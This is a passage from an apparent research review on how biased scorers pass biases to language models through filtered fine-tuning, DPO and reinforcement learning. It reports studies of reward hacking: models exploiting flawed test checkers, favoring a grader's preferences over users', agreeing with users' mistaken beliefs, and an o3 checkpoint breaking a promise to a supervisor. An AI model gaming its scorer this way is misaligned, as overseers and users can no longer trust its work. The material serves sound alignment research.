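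A filter can also transmit a hidden preference when nobody generated the answers with that preference in mind. Feng and colleagues study a method called logit-linear selection, which starts from an existing set of answer pairs. For a prompt p with preferred answer r⁺ and rejected answer r⁻, it computes

w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)],

where π is the teacher model and s is a system prompt that expresses some preference. The score w is high when adding s would make the teacher favor r⁺ more strongly. Training a student by DPO on the highest-scoring pairs can give it the preference in s, with no new text and no visible mention of the preference. The selection rule here is a scorer, and the student picks up its bias from the choice of examples alone. An ordinary reward model could in principle have a similar effect if its scores happened to track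 such a preference, but this rule was built to do so, and it trains on pairs rather than single kept answers.

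## Reinforcement learning against the same scorer

Reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset whose rate of bias can serve as a baseline, so we compare it with reward-filtered fine-tuning by how much each method increases a bias in total. The increases can be similar in theory, but reinforcement learning often produces a larger one in practice. There are exceptions, and almost no studies have run both methods against the same biased scorer.

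### The KL-regularized optimum

Reinforcement learning on language models usually maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, r is the score and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π₀. As Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, show, exactly one distribution achieves the highest expected score for a given KL divergence. It has the form

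π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose a list adds Δr to an answer's score, and the scores of answers with and without lists otherwise follow the same distribution. The optimum then multiplies the odds of a list by exp(Δr/β). The table applies this to a base rate of 20% (odds of 1 to 4) and Δr = 1. The last column is for a scorer that rewards only lists.

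| β | Odds multiplied by | Lists at the optimum | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 40% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 65% | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 55 | 93% | 1.27 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | Over 99.9% | 1.61 |

A limit on KL divergence does little to stop a model from overusing a feature that is already common. If one in five of the original model's answers contains a list, a model that puts a list in every answer but otherwise keeps the original's relative probabilities has a KL divergence of only log 5, or 1.61. That is less than the 1.84 that the standard formula gives for best-of-16. For a feature that starts in one answer out of 10,000, the same change produces a divergence of log 10,000, or 9.2, so the limit mainly restricts rare features.

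Yang and colleagues proved that best-of-n sampling approaches the same optimum as answers get longer, if n equals e raised to the KL divergence of the optimum. Their proof assumes that the model picks each token independently and that the score is a sum of contributions from single tokens, neither of which is true of real language models. The match can also be good for short answers. In an example with a vocabulary of three tokens and answers ten tokens long, best-of-n was already very close to the optimum at n ≈ 3.

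The bell-curve scorer from the discussion of larger pools gives a similar result. If answers with lists win 75% of mixed pairs and the base rate is 20%, best-of-16 picks an answer with a list 54% of the time. The KL-regularized optimum with the same divergence produces one 57% of the time. The two rates differ slightly because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, while the optimum also depends on their size.

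Yang and colleagues also prove more generally that if a method stays within the same KL divergence as the optimum and its average score falls short by ε, then its divergence from the optimum is at most ε/β. A method that scores nearly as well at the same KL divergence must therefore produce nearly the same answers, including their biases. The shortfall has to be very small, though, because with β = 0.25, even a shortfall of 0.01 allows a 14-point difference in the rate of lists.

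A filter can even reproduce the reinforcement learning optimum exactly. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) gives the standard recipe, which accepts each answer with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible score. If answers with lists score 1, all others score 0 and β is 0.25, the filter accepts every answer with a list and 1.8% of the others, and 93% of the accepted answers contain lists. A model that learned to match this data would show the bias as strongly as that optimum does. Any gap between the two methods must therefore come from how strong a filter developers use and how far they train.

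### Why reinforcement learning usually moves further

Best-of-n always draws its candidates from the original model. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the model that the previous update produced, so small changes compound. If every update multiplies the odds of a list by 1.05, the share of responses with lists rises from 20% to 97% in 100 updates.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that KL divergence in reinforcement learning without a penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas for best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), best-of-12,500 corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4, while most of the reinforcement learning runs stayed below 150 and some went higher. Reaching 150 with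 best-of-n would take more than 10^65 draws per prompt, though this comparison is rough because the two KL figures are calculated differently.

Reinforcement learning also uses the answers that a filter throws away. A model trained only on filtered answers "isn't told what not to do, only what to do more of", according to the tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025). In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt. Each answer gets an advantage equal to its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer in a group of four scores 1 and the others score 0, the advantages are 1.73 for the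 first and −0.58 for each of the rest. A best-of-4 filter would keep the first answer and discard the other three.

Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify small biases. Suppose three answers score 5.00 and a fourth scores 5.41 only because of its triple spaces, a bonus like the one Wang and colleagues measured. The advantages are the same as when one answer is right and three are wrong. So when answers are otherwise tied, a minor quirk of the scorer produces as strong a training signal as a real difference in quality.

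Reinforcement learning also lacks the limit, set by n, that keeps rare flaws rare in filtered data. Once a flaw becomes more common, later batches contain more examples of it to reward.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze this feedback for checkers that either accept or reject an answer. Assuming that the checker accepts every correct answer, they ask when wrong answers make up a growing share of the accepted ones, and find that this depends on two effects. The first always favors wrong answers and, other things being equal, gets stronger as their share grows, because accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to how often the model writes them. The second depends on whether the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones also favor accepted errors over correct answers. It can add to the first effect or outweigh it, so the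 share of wrong answers does not always grow, and a condition that holds early in training may fail later.

Moya and colleagues also prove that even a complete training record cannot reveal the problem, because the scores, answers and updates would be identical whether or not some accepted answers were wrong. Detecting the errors requires outside information, such as an audit of some accepted answers.

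### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues were the first to carefully compare best-of-n and reinforcement learning against the same scorers. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality. They used its comparisons of pairs of answers to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against the proxies, using either best-of-n or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, and tracked the gold score.

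With either method, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fit the gold score R well:

- best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between methods and depend on the size of the proxy. Best-of-n peaks at d = a/(2b), and reinforcement learning peaks where log d = a/b − 1. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

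Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence both to improve the answers and to make them worse. Some of that divergence was unrelated to the score, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods optimize. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted gold score against proxy score. Reinforcement learning did somewhat worse at first but reached a higher peak gold score.

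This suggests that two models with the same score from a biased scorer may be about equally biased, whichever method produced them. Reinforcement learning would then tend to end with more bias because it reaches higher scores. But the experiments didn't test this directly, because they measured overall quality rather than individual features and applied best-of-n without fine-tuning any model on the selected answers.

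Gao and colleagues attribute most of the eventual decline to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers are consistently better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps. They mention seeing models optimized this way give very long answers when a short one would have been better.

Coste and colleagues later reproduced the general pattern with open models. They then trained five proxies that differed only in their random seeds and scored each answer by the lowest of the five scores. This removed the decline in quality in best-of-n but only reduced it in PPO, where removing the decline also required a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. A combined scorer that is safe enough for filtering can therefore still have flaws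 that matter in reinforcement learning.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, even though they train no separate reward model. A length penalty did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the peak depends on the proxy's training data by varying the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gain in gold score grew roughly with √(log M). Their theory implies that a developer should let the KL divergence grow only with log M, so each tenfold increase in comparisons allows only the same fixed increase in KL divergence.

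Aouad and colleagues also provide the best test so far of whether best-of-n and the KL-regularized optimum behave alike on real answers. For each of 128 prompts, they drew 8,192 answers from a 4-billion-parameter model. They then compared picking the best of n with reweighting the answers by exp(r/β), which approximates the optimum. The same law fitted both almost equally well. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, it explained 99.2% of the variation for best-of-n and 99.1% for reweighting. They did not train a model with either method, so the result supports the theory about the target but not the assumption that training reaches it.

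Quality does not always fall in an actual training run. In *Ultra-DPO* (2026), a GRPO model's win rate against the original model rose with its reward throughout the tested range, though a longer run might have shown a decline. A DPO model's win rate peaked and then fell, even as the model kept getting better at telling preferred answers from rejected ones.

### A keyword tied to answer quality

Hahm and colleagues tracked one feature, the keyword "AI", through best-of-n, PPO and DPO. They first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on answers written by GPT-4.1-mini. The accurate, safe answers used the keyword repeatedly, while the unhelpful or harmful ones did not use it. They tied use of the keyword to the phrase "can you", and the fine-tuned model used it in 42.4% of its answers to prompts with that phrase and 11.8% of its answers to other prompts.

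GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a training pair. Only the preferred answer contained the keyword in 41.2% of pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. Human raters who followed the same procedure produced a similar imbalance, 36.1% against 1.3%. GPT-4.1 did not favor the word itself, since it chose the answer without the keyword 79.4% of the time when two answers had similar content.

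The reward model trained on these pairs developed a bias toward the keyword. On new pairs with similar content, it scored the version with the keyword higher 76.9% of the time, with an average score of 5.84 with the keyword and 5.23 without it. PPO against this reward model and DPO on the same pairs produced the rise from 19% to 100% described earlier, compared with 60% for best-of-16.

The 100% rate is roughly what the formula for the optimum predicts. The PPO runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.001, so an average score difference of 0.61 would multiply the odds of the keyword by e^610. A penalty this weak could barely limit the bias. A larger β might have produced a much lower rate.

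The 60% isn't necessarily typical of filtering either. In another experiment, Hahm and colleagues left out the link to "can you", so the model used the keyword about half the time on all kinds of prompts. Best-of-n then came close to the highest rates it could reach.

| Answers drawn (n) | Selected answers with the keyword | Ceiling at this base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 45% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 70% |
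| 4 | 81.6% | 91% |
| 8 | 93.6% | 99% |
| 16 | 97.2% | Nearly 100% |

This version had no PPO or DPO run, but neither method could have exceeded 97.2% by more than 2.8 points. The large gap in the main experiment therefore depended partly on how rarely the model used the keyword on many of that experiment's prompts.

The best-of-n figures, including the 60%, describe selected answers, not the output of a model fine-tuned on them. The 100% for PPO and DPO does describe the output of trained models, so the experiment cannot show how reward-filtered fine-tuning compares with reinforcement learning.

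Further tests showed that the increase came from the link between the keyword and answer quality. Four outside reward models all scored answers without the keyword higher when content was similar. Best-of-n with these models still raised the keyword rate, because the answers with the keyword were better. Best-of-16 raised the rate from 11.0% to 33.2% when answers with the keyword were only slightly better, but did not raise it when the two kinds were about equally good.

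Hahm and colleagues also ran a test closer to ordinary practice than their others, using a biased scorer and models with no built-in link between the keyword and quality. They trained new reward models on the biased pairs and used them in PPO on two of these "clean" models. The keyword rate rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. These figures come from the point in training with the best win rate, so longer runs might produce higher rates. Still, both are far below 100%, which suggests that the main result depended heavily on a model built to make the keyword a reliable sign of a good answer.

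Attempts to fix the reward model showed a trade-off between limiting the bias and achieving a high win rate. With two designs meant to resist such biases, PPO raised the keyword rate only to 59% and 67%, but the win rates reached only 64% and 70%. With a third design, the win rate was above 90%, but every answer contained the keyword.

### Growth during training

In most projects, the bias is less artificial than a planted keyword. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GRPO with an LLM judge that checked answers against rubrics from *RubricHub*. Every 25 training iterations, they examined the criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied. They counted a new mark as wrong if three stronger models all rejected it.

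With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

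Part of the rise in the share of wrong credits could occur without the answers getting worse. These percentages cover only newly credited criteria, and a model may actually meet the easy ones early in training. It would then earn fewer correct new credits, so the wrong share would rise even if the model gained wrong credits at a constant pace. The decline on HealthBench is better evidence that the answers got worse.

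The judge made more errors as training went on, but the kinds of error barely changed. It gave credit for answers that met only part of a criterion, for claims that the answer merely implied, and for content on the right general topic. A filter that selects more strongly for an existing feature has a similar effect, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on filtered answers for comparison.

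Even with a more accurate judge, the trained model's answers became longer and less factually accurate. Judges using the rubrics, which rewarded complete coverage, preferred the trained model to the original, while judges without rubrics preferred the original.

How much reinforcement learning lengthens answers depends strongly on the scorer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), GRPO against a length-biased reward doubled Qwen3-8B's average answer length on one benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a reward rescaled to discourage padding, answers averaged 1,178 tokens, and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

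Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, ran DPO on pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scored of five answers. The average length of Llama-3-8B's answers rose from 1,968 to 2,193 (11%) with one ordinary reward model and to 2,368 (20%) with another. When they subtracted a length penalty from the same scores, the average fell below its starting point, to 1,571 and 1,881. The increases without the penalty are far smaller than the doubling under GRPO, but the models, scorers and prompts all differ, so the training method may not explain the gap.

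### When reinforcement learning leaves a flaw or style alone

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports a case where reinforcement learning had surprisingly little effect. The researchers built about 750 programming problems whose checkers had known flaws, covering 26 types of exploit. They trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, varying the settings, the mix of exploits and the number of attempts per problem. Unless prompted to look for exploits, the models learned to use them very slowly or not at all. In one run, the measure of exploitation grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Many of the apparent exploits were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that the tests had missed.

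A model has to write an exploit before training can reward it. If the exploit appears in one answer out of 10,000, about 90% of batches of 1,000 answers contain none. The average step toward the exploit is also tiny. In the simplest case, where training adjusts only the log-odds of a feature, that step is proportional to p(1−p), where p is the feature's current rate. The first step is therefore 1,600 times smaller at a rate of 0.01% than at 20%. Training can reinforce a common habit, such as writing lists, without this delay.

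Rare exploits do sometimes become common. In the loophole experiment above, Qwen3-4B went from almost never cheating to cheating in most of its answers when trained without safeguards. The two results are compatible because the loopholes differed in how easy they were to find and use. The absence of a data ceiling in reinforcement learning therefore allows a rare flaw to spread but doesn't guarantee it.

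Supervised training can also change style more than reinforcement learning does. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified classifier that can express each correct answer in several styles, such as "4" or "four". In reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on correctness, while in supervised training the model learns from a teacher whose answers are always correct but use certain styles more often.

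Liang and colleagues prove that training on the reward does not create a preference among styles if the model starts without one. Supervised training moves the model toward the teacher's preferences, and under some conditions this makes it give wrong answers on a task it had already mastered. Their simulations agree with the theory. For lists, this suggests that supervised training can teach a format that merely happens to be common in good answers, whereas reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness might not.

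One limit on applying this proof to real models is that they already prefer some styles. In Liang and colleagues' classifier, each reward-based update is proportional to the probability of the answer it changes. So if a model writes 80% of its correct answers in prose and 20% as lists, the prose answers get larger updates, and the model can drift further toward prose even though the reward ignores format.

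Second, the supervised model's new preference comes from the teacher, whereas in reward-filtered fine-tuning the candidates often come from the model itself. A filter that ignores style would then keep each style in proportion to how often the model already uses it, so the data would contain no new preference to learn. The contrast in the paper applies better to pipelines like *RubricHub*, where other models write the candidates. It also doesn't cover a scorer that rewards the style directly, which would push the model toward that style under either method.

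### Data volume and direct comparisons

Reinforcement learning usually uses many more answers than a filtered dataset contains, which could explain part of its larger effect. Hou, Zhang and colleagues tested this for reasoning ability in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, drawing eight answers per problem. This raised its average score on other kinds of reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8. They then fine-tuned copies of the original model on datasets of different sizes.

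| Supervised dataset | Size | Reasoning outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer per problem | About 15,000 | Worse than GRPO |
| As many correct answers as GRPO produced | About 39,000 | Slightly worse |
| As many answers as GRPO produced, right or wrong | About 138,000 | About as good |

Data volume therefore accounts for much of the gap in this case. However, the supervised answers came from a larger model or from the model already trained with GRPO. Fine-tuning on them shows that a model can learn from the outputs of reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that filtering the original model's own answers would have worked as well.

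More data should also affect a bias differently from reasoning ability. More examples can bring a model that undershoots its data rate closer to that rate, but they don't raise the rate itself, which depends on the filter. The largest dataset in the table included about 98,000 answers that a correctness filter would have rejected. If a scorer were biased toward lists, adding the rejected answers back would lower the data rate toward the base rate.

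*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It compares GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning of the same 4-billion-parameter model on a counting task. In each comparison, both methods used the same prompts and the same automatic checker. GRPO's accuracy was higher by 10.9 points on a selected set of prompts, 8.4 points on easy prompts and 9.2 points on prompts of mixed difficulty. In the last two comparisons, both methods also sampled the same number of answers. Three rounds of filtering and fine-tuning closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap.

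In two of the comparisons, both methods sampled the same number of answers, so the number of samples cannot explain the whole difference there. The evidence covers one artificial task and one model, with three runs per condition. In an older study, *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), repeated filtering and fine-tuning by contrast matched or beat PPO on reasoning accuracy, although it trained on about ten times as many answers.

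Both studies measured accuracy, using checkers that presumably had few flaws to exploit on these tasks. If GRPO raises a checker's score more than filtering does, it probably also does more than filtering to increase quirks that the checker rewards, because the updates reinforce high-scoring answers whether or not they deserve the score. But this is an inference about bias from results on accuracy, and it may not hold for rare quirks.

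No published experiment appears to have run both reward-filtered fine-tuning and reinforcement learning against the same biased reward model and reported the bias under each. The reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained to favor bold text and lists would suit such a test. A researcher could fine-tune one copy of a model on best-of-16 answers, train another with GRPO, and count the lists each produces, first when both have used the same number of sampled answers and again when both have the same average score. If GRPO led to more lists at equal sample counts but not at equal scores, its greater bias would come from raising the score faster. If it also led to more lists at equal scores, more of its gains would be coming from the scorer's bias.

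## Whether models exploit scorer biases they were not trained on

A scorer usually has several biases, and the filtered answers may show only some of them. If the model picked up the others anyway, a developer who had checked only the data would have had no warning. Researchers use words like "unseen" and "held-out" for three different situations:

- The model shows a trained bias on new prompts. For example, in the DPO experiment by Shinoda and colleagues, training on an ordinary reward model's scores gave sample answers to AlpacaEval prompts more bold text and more paragraph breaks, some of them unnecessary.
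- The model exploits a similar flaw in a new task. For example, a model trained to agree with users' opinions might start choosing programs that game a faulty test.
- The model adopts a different bias of the same scorer, such as flattery after training on lists.

Any successful training carries over to new prompts, but it is much harder to see how a model could pick up a scorer bias it was not trained on. Suppose two scorers both reward lists and differ only in that one also rewards bold text. A developer removes every candidate answer with bold text and keeps the highest-scoring of the rest. Both scorers then pick the same answers, and training on those answers produces the same model. If that model uses more bold text than the original, the scorer's bias toward bold text can't be the reason. Perhaps training on lists also increases bold text, since both are common in formatted answers.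 Or perhaps the model had already learned from some other source what scorers reward.

### Five held-out biases in Llama 3.3 70B

In the most direct experiment on held-out biases, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to exploit biases that they attributed to reward models (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*).

1. They fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents describing about 50 invented biases. Reward models supposedly prefer recipes with chocolate, for instance, and penalize health advice that tells the user to see a doctor.
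2. They drew six answers from this model to each of many ordinary chat prompts. For four of the six, they told the model to maximize a reward model's score and started its response with a plan to exploit the biases. They kept only the final answers, not the planning.
3. A language model listed the biases that each answer could have used and those it did use. An answer's score was the number of biases on both lists.
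4. They held out five biases by removing every example in which one of the five was applicable or used. The other 46 stayed in.
5. They trained one copy of the model with DPO, pairing the two highest-scoring answers to each prompt with the two lowest. They fine-tuned another copy on the high-scoring answers alone.

The scorer therefore counted listed biases and was not a real reward model. For the test, Sheshadri and colleagues generated 100 prompts for each of five of the trained biases and all five held-out ones. They wanted prompts where the bias would be plainly out of place. One suggested prompt for the chocolate bias was a question about what goes into a proper martini.

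Supervised fine-tuning increased the model's use of the trained biases but reduced its use of the held-out biases to below the level reached after training on the documents. DPO increased the use of both, and it had a larger effect on the trained biases than supervised fine-tuning did.

In this experiment, the effect of reward-filtered fine-tuning did not spread to the scorer's other biases. The number of answers is adequate, because a rate based on 500 independent answers has a standard error of at most slightly over 2 percentage points. The number of biases is a bigger concern, because the experiment held out only five, and one or two unusual ones could determine the average.

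### An imperfect filter as the explanation

Use of the held-out biases fell after supervised training, whereas a mere failure to generalize should have left it unchanged. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that it fell because their filter was imperfect. If the classifier sometimes missed that a held-out bias applied, the data would still have contained some examples in which the model could have used the bias but didn't. Training on those examples would teach the model not to use it.

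An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a held-out bias applies to 1,000 answers, and the model uses it in 200 of them. One classifier checks whether the bias applies, and another checks whether the answer uses it. Each misses 20% of true cases, independently of the other, and neither produces false positives.

| | Answers that use the bias | Answers that don't | Share that use it |
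|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Missed by the applicability check | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| Missed by both checks | 8 | 160 | 4.8% |

The filter was meant to remove the subject from the data entirely, but it leaves 168 examples, a data rate of 4.8%. Supervised training pulls the model's rate down from 20% toward 4.8%, as the argument for an exact match predicts.

Sheshadri and colleagues propose that the problem arises if the applicability check is the less accurate of the two. The example shows that it can arise even when both are equally accurate, because an answer that uses the bias can fail either check, while one that doesn't can fail only one. The effect disappears only if the second check catches nothing that the first one missed. Misses seem likely, since the classifier's instructions for the applicability check included both "be inclusive" and "be conservative".

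DPO would largely avoid the problem. If neither answer in a pair contains the held-out bias, the comparison doesn't train the model to avoid it. The preferred answer still uses more of the other biases than the rejected one, so the model can learn to use whichever bias applies. The preferred answers also probably came mostly from the prompt that asked for a high score, and the rejected ones from the plain prompt, so DPO may have trained the model to behave as if it had always been told to maximize its score.

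The filter can't fully explain why DPO did better, because DPO also generalizes better in experiments on other subjects. *Metis-SPECS* (2025) compared DPO with supervised training on the preferred answers alone, using equal amounts of data. Supervised training taught the required answer format faster, but DPO did better when the test required a different format. *BiasFreeBench* (2025), which studies how to remove social biases from language models, found that DPO on one type of bias carried over to other types better than supervised training did. Neither result explains why a model would use held-out biases less than it did at the start.

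That fall could also have happened because supervised training eroded what the model had learned from the documents. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted demographic biases in medical models and found that DPO kept the models closer to the original than supervised fine-tuning did. If the same was true of Llama, supervised training might have done more than DPO to weaken its knowledge of biases that never came up in the training answers. But DPO changed Llama's use of the biases more than supervised training did, so it didn't keep the model closer to its starting point in every respect.

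The simplest test that could distinguish the two explanations is to read a random sample of the training examples and count those in which a held-out bias could have been used but wasn't. If there are almost none, the filter is not the cause.

A researcher could also hold out biases that a program can detect reliably. One of the invented biases concerns how Python variables are named, so removing every example that contains Python code would hold it out completely. If supervised training still made the model use that bias less, erosion would be the better explanation. If the reduction disappeared, the researcher could put back a known number of examples that don't use the bias and check whether the model uses it less as that number grows.

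A better design might keep each held-out bias at its base rate in the training data instead of removing it. The matched rule described earlier for lists could do this. A model that copied its data would then show no change in that bias, so any rise would have to come from training on the other biases.

### Biases described only in the prompt

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested biases that the documents did not mention. They gave the model several news articles, one of which reported that reward models prefer some feature, such as bullet points or certain words. They then asked a question about a different article and checked whether the answer had the feature.

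A model might use bullet points only because it has just read about them. To control for this, other versions of the article attributed the same kind of preference to someone else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. The relevant result is how much more often the model follows a preference attributed to a reward model than one attributed to someone else.

Training increased this difference only slightly in Llama, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. In the earlier model that Sheshadri and colleagues were replicating, based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku, the difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. Haiku was trained with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, while Llama was trained with DPO, so the results could differ because of the training method as much as the model.

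This is a stricter test than the one with five held-out biases because the model could not have learned these preferences in advance. The weak result for Llama suggests that DPO mostly taught it to exploit biases it had read about in training, rather than to satisfy reward models in general.

### What the documents contribute

The main limit of both tests is that the model was told about the biases before it used them. In an ordinary pipeline, nobody tells the model what its scorer's biases are, and training it to write lists would not reveal that the scorer also favors chocolate in recipes. The results therefore show that training on some known biases can increase the use of other known biases, but not that a model can discover a bias that is missing from its data.

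The limit matters less for well-known biases. Many papers discuss reward models that favor long or flattering answers, and current models were probably trained on some of them. A model could therefore connect lists with flattery, but it could hardly make such a connection for an obscure bias like the one toward triple spaces.

Sheshadri and colleagues found one sign that their model had connected the biases internally. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature was active both on the documents describing the invented biases and when the finished model showed three of them, which were adding needless decimals to numbers, recommending films and urging users to vote. In the original Llama, the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, so its link to the biases is only a correlation.

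Training a model on text about exploitation can change its behavior, even without any examples of exploitation. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues generated two sets of documents about Claude, Anthropic's model. One set describes Claude as always exploiting flaws in its reward when it can, and the other describes it as never doing so. The researchers further trained several base models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks with an incentive to exploit the stated goal. One task was to list likely campaign donors, with the list judged only by the donors' number and wealth.

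| Model | Before | After "always exploits" | After "never exploits" |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL (internal model) | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku base model | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The rates roughly doubled in these two models, but the increases were only 3 to 4 points. One of the other models showed no increase. The documents also described how Claude behaves, whereas the documents for Llama described what reward models prefer, so the effects may differ.

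After more realistic training, the increase in the most harmful behaviors almost disappeared, and the other effects that remained were much weaker. The effects tended to survive reinforcement learning better than supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues think this is because reinforcement learning trained the model on its own answers rather than on answers from elsewhere. These results give some support to erosion as an explanation for Llama's drop, though Llama was trained on its own answers.

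In another test, Hu and colleagues first gave models supervised training, after which the models showed almost no sign of reasoning about reward. They then ran reinforcement learning in an environment that rewarded exploits. All the models exploited more, but those trained on the "always exploits" documents reasoned about reward far more often than the others. What models learn from documents can thus have little visible effect until later training makes it apparent.

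Comparing the trained Llama model with the one that had only read the documents removes the direct effect of reading them, but not the effect of that reading on later training. The missing control is a copy of Llama trained on the same DPO pairs without the documents. If that copy's use of the held-out biases did not increase, the spread of training to those biases would depend on knowing about them.

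### Grader preferences learned after training

A more recent experiment reversed the order, teaching models what a grader rewards only after their main training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a model on opposite sets of documents. In one set, the automatic grader used in training rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while another party, such as users, prefers ordinary loops. The other set swaps these preferences. If the first copy uses comprehensions more often than the second, the model favors the grader's preference over the other party's, and the difference between the two rates measures how strongly.

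The difference averaged 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and was 86 points in a version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to exploit coding tasks. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, it rose from 2 to 15 points. *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a summary of the paper, points out that the documents never mentioned the exploits from that training, and takes the results as evidence of a broad tendency to satisfy the grader. But the figures come from one stylistic feature on short Python tasks, so it is unclear how broad the tendency is.

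Models may learn to exploit a scorer's biases without deliberate training on exploits. Højmark and colleagues also studied checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool and could finish the task only by breaking the promise. A late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time when told that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% when told that it rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

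Supervised fine-tuning on filtered answers can produce the same tendency. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b act on behalf of the grader and kept only the attempts whose final action matched the grader's wishes. They then rewrote the reasoning to present pleasing the grader as the model's own goal, and fine-tuned on the result. The difference between the grader and users was 81 points in the grader's favor.

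So supervised training can lead a model to exploit preferences it was not trained on. The examples in this case stated the motive, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues had removed the planning from Llama's answers, so the training data contained chocolate in recipes and needless decimals but not the reason for them. Most developers don't write such motives into their data. But if the filter checks only the final answer, a model's own reasoning may contain them, as the experiment with honest programs suggests.

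### New tasks with similar flaws

There is more evidence on new tasks than on new biases of the same scorer. An early study, *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* (Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues, 2024), used repeated best-of-n filtering and fine-tuning on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old. The researchers built eight sets of multiple-choice questions on which a bad answer gets the higher score. Four were for training, including one that rewarded agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and four were for testing. In one of the test sets, the model chose between a good program that failed a faulty test and a useless one that passed every test.

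In each of 15 rounds, the model wrote five answers to each of 100 prompts from every training set, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring answers. The model could reason in a scratchpad that did not affect the score. By the end, it gave the bad answer on the test sets 2.6 times as often as at the start. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point on a task about sorting emails to 19 points on a task about choosing between programs. The model also referred more often in its reasoning to how someone would evaluate the answer, which may be how the behavior spread between tasks.

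The 2.6-fold increase is relative to the model before training, and there was no control trained on unselected answers. Such a control could matter because when the researchers fine-tuned the model on honest, helpful answers written by GPT-4, it also exploited flaws more often in most settings.

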